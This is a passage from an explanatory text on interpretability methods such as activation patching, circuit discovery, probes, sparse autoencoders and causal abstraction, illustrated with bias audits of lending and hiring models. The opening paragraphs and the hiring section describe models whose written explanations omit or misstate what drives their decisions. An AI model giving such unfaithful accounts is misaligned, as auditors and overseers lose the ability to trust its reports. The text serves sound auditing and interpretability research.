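The reasons a language model gives when asked, and the reasoning it writes before it answers, are outputs of the model and need not reflect what produced its decision. Tonneau and colleagues similarly warn that their models' guesses of race may depend on how the question was framed rather than on what the models represent internally.

Training could also make a model's explanations omit information that affects its decisions. If a lender penalised a model whenever its explanations mentioned an applicant's address, the mentions might disappear while the address continued to affect decisions. An explanation that mentions the address is still a useful lead, because the auditor can change the address and see whether the decision changes.

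Researchers can test a model by changing its input, without relying on the model's explanation of its own decisions, but this cannot show whether a name affected a decision by suggesting race or by suggesting class. They would have to intervene on values inside the network to separate the two.

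## Tracing an effect through the parts of a neural network

One part of a language model might respond to the race that a name suggests, and another part to the social class. Researchers can change the values in one part while leaving the others alone.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. A series of *layers* then updates these lists, and the model uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model computes the numbers, called *activations*, anew for each input, while its weights stay fixed after training. A *neuron* is one position in a list of activations. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. After "The nurse said that", for example, a head can move information about "nurse" to "that", where the model predicts the next word. Each layer contains several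 attention heads and an *MLP block*, a group of neurons that processes each token separately.

Researchers apply mediation analysis to a network by treating the input as the treatment, a neuron or attention head as the mediator, and the output as the outcome. They can compute Y(1, M(0)), which nobody can observe for a borrower, in two runs. They store the neuron's activation on one input, then run the network on the other input with the stored value substituted. Hidden confounders are not a problem, because the researchers set both the input and the neuron. The result describes only the model, so it is evidence about what the model relies on, not about what causes default.

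### From "nurse" to "man"

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for interpreting networks, credit Vig and colleagues with making this approach popular in 2020. The experiment measured gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a family of models that is tiny by current standards. One example works as follows:

1. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14.
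2. After "The man said that", it gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.
3. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To find how much of this effect passes through a particular neuron, the researchers combined one sentence with the neuron's activation from the other:

| Sentence | Neuron's activation comes from | Change from the original ratio |
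|---|---|---|
| "The man said that" | "The man said that" | Total effect |
| "The man said that" | "The nurse said that" | Natural direct effect |
| "The nurse said that" | "The man said that" | Natural indirect effect |

They did this for 2,873 sentences about professions, replacing stereotypically male ones with "woman". The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training.

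The total effect also includes the effect of ordinary grammar, since "he" is the usual pronoun for a man. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 in the first step, but its total effect would still be 12.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect might therefore represent "man" and have little to do with the stereotype.

To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", then changed "she" to "he". The mediators were the attention weights, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier word.

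The effects were concentrated in a few parts of the network. In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as replacing those of all 144. For the profession sentences, 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Many of the other parts reduced the effect, so they were not all inactive.

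Across the GPT-2 models, the separate indirect effects of the heads nearly summed to the joint effect of all heads, with a difference of between 0.7% and 11.3%. The direct and indirect effects together came close to the total effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that heads work mostly independently, while neurons amplify each other.

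Part of this contrast probably comes from measuring effects as ratios. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 alone, but together they have an effect of 99, even if neither influences the other. If two heads each multiply it by 1.1, each has an effect of 0.1 alone, and together they have an effect of 0.21, which is close to the sum. The total effect in the experiment on heads was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, so the heads' separate effects could nearly add up to the total even if heads and neurons combine in the same way.

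### Activation patching

*Activation patching* means replacing an internal value of a network during one run with the value it had on another input, and observing the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose a part of the network, such as one attention head.
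3. Run the Louvre prompt and store the part's activations.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt, but replace the part's activations with the stored ones.
5. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat this for every part of interest.

The choice of the other prompt determines which parts the experiment can reveal. Using the Louvre prompt reveals parts that respond to the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would reveal parts that respond to the language. Neither would reveal a part that does the same thing for both prompts being compared. To separate race from class in a hiring model, an auditor could patch between names that signal the same race but different classes. Such names may be rare, though, since Morla and colleagues found that models' class associations closely followed their race associations.

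A patch normally affects everything that comes after it. *Path patching* passes the replaced value to only one later part, which isolates a path-specific effect. It can show, for example, whether a head influences the output only through a particular neuron or also directly.

Researchers can also replace an activation with its average over many inputs, or with zero. Suppose a small network computes the full-records score in two steps, using a single neuron N for neighbourhood:

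- N = 3Z + 10
- Score = N + 20 − 2S

For an applicant with Z = 2 and S = 7, the replacements give very different results:

| Value given to N | N | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 16 | 22 | – |
| That of an applicant with Z = 0 | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Average over all borrowers | 13 | 19 | −3 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | −16 |

Replacing the neuron's value with another applicant's shows what the score would be if the neuron received a better neighbourhood. Replacing it with the average shows what happens when the neuron no longer distinguishes this applicant from others. Setting it to zero has no such meaning here, because that also removes the constant 10. The applicant would need a Z of about −3.3, well outside the normal range, to get a score of 6 with the same savings.

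*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale, where 1 is the part's own value and −1 is its value on the contrasting input. In the table, replacing the part's value with its average is at 0 on this scale, and replacing it with zero is at about −4.3. Setting a neuron to zero can therefore be a much larger intervention than swapping in its value from another input, so researchers who use different replacements may disagree about the neuron's importance even if neither has made a mistake.

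Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing replacement activations. Patching in activations from a carefully matched input gives precise results but misses relevant parts whose activations are the same on both inputs. Using averages or zeros catches more parts, including incidental ones. For instance, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are" after that word, even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

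### Sufficient parts and necessary parts

Patching can go in either direction between a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and one that does not. If copying a part's activation from the first prompt's run into the second's restores the behaviour, that part is *sufficient* to restore it. If copying the activation the other way destroys the behaviour, the part is *necessary* to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

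Suppose a lender's network holds the neighbourhood term, 3Z, in two neurons, and the next layer adds either the larger or the smaller of the two values to the score. Both neurons have the value 6 when Z = 2 and 0 when Z = 0.

| Change to one neuron | Next layer uses the larger value | Next layer uses the smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 6, when Z = 0 | Score rises by 6 | No change |
| From 6 to 0, when Z = 2 | No change | Score falls by 6 |

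Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary with the larger value, and necessary but not sufficient with the smaller one. An auditor who ran only one of the tests could therefore conclude that neither neuron matters, even though the two are the network's only source of information about neighbourhood.

A part late in the network can also look sufficient because it receives the output of earlier parts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored activation already reflects what the head copied. Removing either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Copying the whole final layer would likewise always restore the behaviour, without showing how the network produces it.

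The effect of patching a part depends on how much its value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its value on one input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a single block of a network. In the small network with neuron N, patching N between two applicants from equally disadvantaged areas changes nothing, but setting N to zero lowers the score by 16 if Z = 2.

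Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran versions of both tests on a network that sorts images into ten classes. To test sufficiency, they chose eight filters (units that detect visual patterns) associated with a class and amplified them on images of something else. This changed the prediction to the chosen class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. To test necessity, they set the eight filters for an image's true class to zero. Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random filters.

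The comparison with random filters matters because damage to almost any part of a network can reduce accuracy. But the evidence for sufficiency is weaker than it looks, because the researchers multiplied the activations by 30 to 70. Values that extreme may force a prediction that the filters would not produce in normal operation.

### Parts that make up for a missing one

A network can keep working after researchers remove a part it normally relies on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help write the correct name. The model's *logit*, the raw score behind a word's probability, is 2.57 higher for "Mary" than for "John". Removing the three heads lowers this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.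 Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

Testing heads one at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both the main heads and the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that testing single heads in the intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They measure the effect of removing each candidate, first with the main heads in place and then with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much this effect grows.

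This method identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network reached 0.665. When researchers first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups seem to be specific to these main heads. The method requires researchers to already know the main heads.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup parts switch on when another part fails. They asked four newer language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Some other parts made the correct answer less likely, even in the intact model. As they weakened the main signal, this negative effect shrank roughly in proportion, and when they reversed the signal, many of these parts began to make the correct answer more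 likely.

On this account, removing the main neurons releases a *counterweight* that was already active. Of 81 later parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded clearly and roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers had selected parts whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for the whole network. In the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved like counterweights.

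An auditor can detect a counterweight while the network is intact because it opposes the output, but a dormant backup appears only after the main part is removed. In either case, a head that responds to addresses may be important even if removing it leaves the lending decisions unchanged. Changing the address in the application is still the better test of whether the model uses addresses at all, because it includes every route through the network.

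### Choosing the unit

Mueller and colleagues consider what mediates a model's refusal of a request. It might be a concept of toxicity, or something that merely accompanies toxicity in the training data, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on the mention might refuse a harmless question about that group, so a model that relies on toxicity is more likely to behave well on new requests.

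An experimenter could patch activations from a harmless request that mentions a group into a similar request that does not. If the model then refuses, the mention probably influenced the decision. But patching a whole layer copies everything in it, so the experimenter could not tell whether the mention led directly to the refusal or first made the model treat the request as toxic. To distinguish these, the experimenter would need to patch a smaller unit and find further evidence of what that unit represents.

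| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | Mixes many kinds of information |
| Attention head | There are fairly few, and they show how information moves between words | Usually has several roles |
| Neuron | Small and easy to list | Often responds to unrelated things |
| Direction (a weighted combination of neurons) | Can match a concept more closely | There are infinitely many, and finding useful ones usually requires extra training |

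Mueller and colleagues think the choice of which parts to study should depend on the goal. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough for finding roughly where a behaviour arises. Someone with a definite hypothesis about the mechanism can look for combinations of neurons that match the variables in that hypothesis. If there is no hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with directions that a separate program learns from the activations.

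Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of parts and connections responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of different units in five language models and six tasks. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, then defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

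When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, a task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for an individual example. But removing it hurt performance on the task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit did. When the units were neurons, removing the task's own circuit hurt performance much more than removing another task's circuit did, but it covered only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical example.

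A circuit of attention heads and blocks could look necessary for refusals only because almost every task needs it, while a circuit of neurons might be specific to refusals but account for few of them well. Researchers also need to test a circuit on other tasks, because comparing the damage from disabling it with the damage from disabling a random set of parts would not show whether those tasks need it too.

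### How stable are discovered circuits?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from limited data. A typical method scores the effect of each connection on many inputs, combines the scores, and keeps the connections that score highest. When they calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often about half its average. Exact calculation is slow, so most researchers use an approximation. With one common approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

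These differences carry over to the circuits. Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the full model's |
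|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling may give the lowest overlap because it repeats some examples and leaves out others, so each run has less variety to learn from. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

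Changing the method's settings had even larger effects. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, two versions of the method produced circuits for comparing years, one with 10 connections and the other with 28. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of inputs, so neither was preferable based on how well it reproduced the model's answers.

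Similarly, Li and Subramani found that the overlap between the circuits of heads and blocks that two methods produced for the same task averaged 0.23. The overlap between circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks averaged 0.56, so the choice of method could affect the circuit more than the choice of task.

Méloux and colleagues studied three simple language tasks and calculated exact effects only in GPT-2 small. Their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core of connections when the others vary.

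In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a copying task, in which a model repeats the token that followed an earlier sequence. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal values between common and rare tokens also supported the conclusion that the models used the same computation for both.

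The researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules to check that their tests could detect real differences, and the tests distinguished them. Finding different circuits is therefore not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If two sets of connections make nearly the same contribution to the output, each can reproduce the behaviour even when they share few connections.

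Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This better describes what the model usually does, but if a lender deleted those connections to stop its model from using addresses, addresses could still affect the model's output through other connections.

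## Identifying what an internal mediator represents

Suppose a lender finds an attention head that carries much of the effect of an applicant's address on the decision. The head might represent neighbourhood disadvantage, the applicant's race, or something else correlated with both. Activation patching can show that the head affects the decision, but not which of these it represents.

### Probes

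A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes became popular for studying language models in the late 2010s, but Mueller and colleagues note that researchers often did not verify their claims with interventions.

The small lending network described earlier stores neighbourhood in a neuron, N = 3Z + 10, and uses it to compute the score. Suppose the network also has a neuron that stores shopping habits, but nothing later depends on it. A probe could predict shopping habits perfectly from that neuron, although they don't affect the score. A probe on N could also identify an applicant's group 84% of the time, as the auditor did using Z. The network uses N, but N contains nothing about group beyond what neighbourhood reveals.

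A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change it.

### Sparse features and the nurses and professors

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions that are easier to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate model that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

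x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + error

Each vᵢ is the direction of a *sparse feature*, and fᵢ(x) is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is constant across inputs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many features as neurons, and the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

A person labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely. The label is only an interpretation, and the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not to find what the network uses. Marks and colleagues therefore also estimated each feature's indirect effect on the output.

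They tested the approach on a classifier that read professional biographies. In its training data, every professor was male and every nurse was female, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. The experiment had four steps:

1. Find the features with the largest effects on the classifier. There were 67.
2. Inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the person's profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote language associated with women.
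3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer agrees with the person's gender, which would be 50% if the two were unrelated.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
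|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features worked almost as well as training on balanced data, although no labelled example indicated that gender was the wrong cue. The people who inspected the features supplied that knowledge. The evidence covers only two professions and one model with 70 million parameters.

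A lender's reviewers would find it harder to decide what to do about a feature that responds to disadvantaged neighbourhoods because, unlike gender here, it would be relevant to the outcome.

### Removing race and gender from hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the gaps in interview rates were small. When the prompts also described a real company, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. None of the models' written justifications mentioned race or gender.

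The researchers then edited the activations of four open models:

1. They ran each model on synthetic cases and averaged the activations for each group, such as Black and White people.
2. They took the difference between the two averages, rescaled it, and used it as a direction u of length 1.
3. They found the midpoint b between the groups along that direction.
4. They replaced every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, in every layer and at every token.

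Every candidate then had the same value along the race direction and the same value along the gender direction. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5.

Setting the directions to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Setting the directions to zero instead severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

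Another test gives some evidence of what the race direction represents. The researchers removed names from résumés and added membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and removing the directions learned from the synthetic cases greatly reduced this bias. The direction therefore seems to capture something that the two kinds of signal share. Race is the obvious candidate, but an impression of social class could be part of it.

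Neither cost measure shows whether the edited models still choose good candidates. The paired résumés had the same qualifications, so the test could not reveal a loss of useful information that is linked to race. In the lending example, that loss can be almost total. Suppose a network represents each applicant only by Z and S. The groups' averages differ by 2 in Z and by −1 in S, so a simplified version of the method, without the rescaling, gives everyone the same value of 2Z − S. The full-records formula then produces

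21.2 − 0.2Z − 0.4S

The gap between the groups is zero, but a worse neighbourhood now *lowers* the score slightly. The excess error is 28.2, compared with 28 from giving every applicant the same score. Group was present in this network only through its two mediators, so removing group removed them too. A language model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for race to be separate from qualifications, but a developer would have to check that the two are separate.

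### Causal abstraction

Removing a direction tests whether it matters. *Causal abstraction* tests a more specific claim, that part of a network plays the same role as a variable in a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on how networks compute their outputs. A typical test works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow, with a named intermediate variable.
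2. Choose a part of the network that might hold that variable.
3. Patch that part with its value from another input.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

The share of swaps for which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Replacing a neuron's value with its value for another applicant can distinguish a neighbourhood neuron from a group neuron where a probe could not. One algorithm for the small lending network adds 3 points for each unit of disadvantage, Z. A rival algorithm classifies the applicant as group 1 if Z is above 1, then adds 6 points for that group. Changing N from its value for an applicant with Z = 0 to its value for one with Z = 2 should raise the score by 6 under both algorithms. If the second applicant has Z = 0.8 instead, the first algorithm predicts a rise of 2.4 and the rival predicts none. The network's score rises by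 2.4, so N represents neighbourhood rather than a guess about group.

In larger networks, a variable is rarely stored in a single neuron. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which may match the variable. *Distributed alignment search* trains this map so that swapping those numbers between inputs produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation, so the search looks for a direction or set of directions in the activations. But because training rewards the predicted outputs, the search may find a way to produce them that the network doesn't normally use.

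### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, which has no effect on the output
- h₂ = 0 for every input, although changing it would affect the output
- h₃ = x, which carries the signal

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. When x = 1, patching in the value of h₃ from an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has the same effect. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, so copying the difference along this direction adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ has no effect because that unit is *disconnected* from the output, but the change activates h₂, which is normally *dormant*, and this adds 4 to the output.

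Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* and report a real case in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, they trained two directions to carry information about the order of the names. One was in an MLP block that earlier research had found unimportant, and the other was in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

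| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Most of the first direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, while the second direction's effect hardly depended on one. Such illusions may be common, because the next step compresses the MLP block's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions disconnected.

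In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that real inputs also vary along disconnected dimensions, so a direction that faithfully describes the network can have a disconnected part. They apply the same test to h₃ in the copying network and find that only 20% of its effect remains, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

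That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, preserves the whole effect. But the same is true of the illusory direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the units' roles in the example are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer would swap them.

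Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part is important if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

In a later study, *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use a different check. They compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the copying network, h₃ and the illusory direction each raise the output by 4, and the remaining perpendicular direction lowers it by 4, so the total is 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect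 than the whole only when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

Such excesses are common. In one small model that judged film reviews, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement instead of making the effect as large as possible. By this standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspicious, because patching the whole MLP block had a small opposite effect. But the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream, by 17 points. An excess is therefore a reason to distrust the size of an effect, but it does not prove that the direction is meaningless.

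### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

Alignment maps do not have to be rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm can be matched to any network, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can,
- every layer preserves all the information about the input,
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output,
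- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the output the algorithm requires and supply an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. With complex maps, the researchers achieved perfect accuracy on a version of the Mary and John task even in untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in a trained model. However, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a suitable map. In another task, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map they tried.

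Research on probes had a similar problem, because a complex probe can learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be allowed to be. Allowing only linear maps would rule out the worst cases but also miss anything the network represents nonlinearly.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. Their example starts with an ordinary English language model, which makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). The subject's gender should not affect the verb. They imagine adding a neuron g that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron connects to nothing later in the model, so the model's behavior does not change.

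Suppose the model chooses the verb from its value n along another direction, using a singular verb when n is negative and a plural one when n is positive. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have n = −1, so both continue with "is". A linear map can describe the same activations by g and n − g instead of g and n:

1. For the man, g = −1 and n = −1, so n − g = 0.
2. The experimenter replaces g with the woman's value, 1, and leaves n − g at 0.
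3. Converting back gives n = 1, so the model continues with "are".

Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. A rotation is more limited, because patching along the direction halfway between the g and n axes would raise both by 1, leaving n at 0, on the boundary. But if g took the values −3 and 3, n would rise to 2 and the rotation would also work.

A *parasite feature* combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates inputs by some property, with a *steering direction*, which changes the output, even though the network does not connect them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can combine the two directions whenever the property separates the inputs cleanly enough and the directions are not parallel. Unlike the illusions in Makelov and colleagues' study, a parasite feature does not need a disconnected or a dormant direction,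 so the network may use both directions for other purposes.

In their first experiment, they looked for the gender example in real models, without adding a neuron. They used rotations alone and rotations followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions. The adjusted maps had strong effects in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best adjusted map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so the adjustment was not always necessary.

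The second experiment looked for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, one that records whether to carry a one. A model might use it when adding 27 and 64. If so, replacing the variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but the adjusted map appeared to reveal it.

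Further tests suggested that it was a parasite. Using the same property, the researchers could train maps to shift the sum by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each. No sensible method of addition uses a carried one to change the answer by 7. Removing the two dimensions also lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weaker evidence, because other parts of the model may have compensated. The model could still represent the carried one in a more complicated way.

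The study gives no formal checklist, but its experiments suggest four checks:

- **Map the surrounding space.** The researchers moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. For the parasites, the property varied along one diagonal and the output along the other. For genuine number agreement, the inputs already lay in the region that produced their own verb form.
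- **Remove the directions.** If the network needs them, its performance should fall by more than when random directions are removed.
- **Try outputs that the property should not control.** If these maps work equally well, success with the expected output means little.
- **Compare with a feature that is already well understood.** A genuine feature shows whether the other checks can recognise one.

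The gender example allows an even simpler test. Replacing "man" with "woman" leaves the verb singular, so gender cannot be controlling it. This test would not expose the parasite in the addition example, because changing the digits does change the sum. A hiring model poses the same difficulty, because changing a name may change the decision. An auditor who then finds a "race" direction still has to rule out a parasite. One way is to train the same kind of map to make an irrelevant property, such as the résumé's date format, control the decision. If that works just as well, finding the "race" direction is little evidence that the model acted on race.
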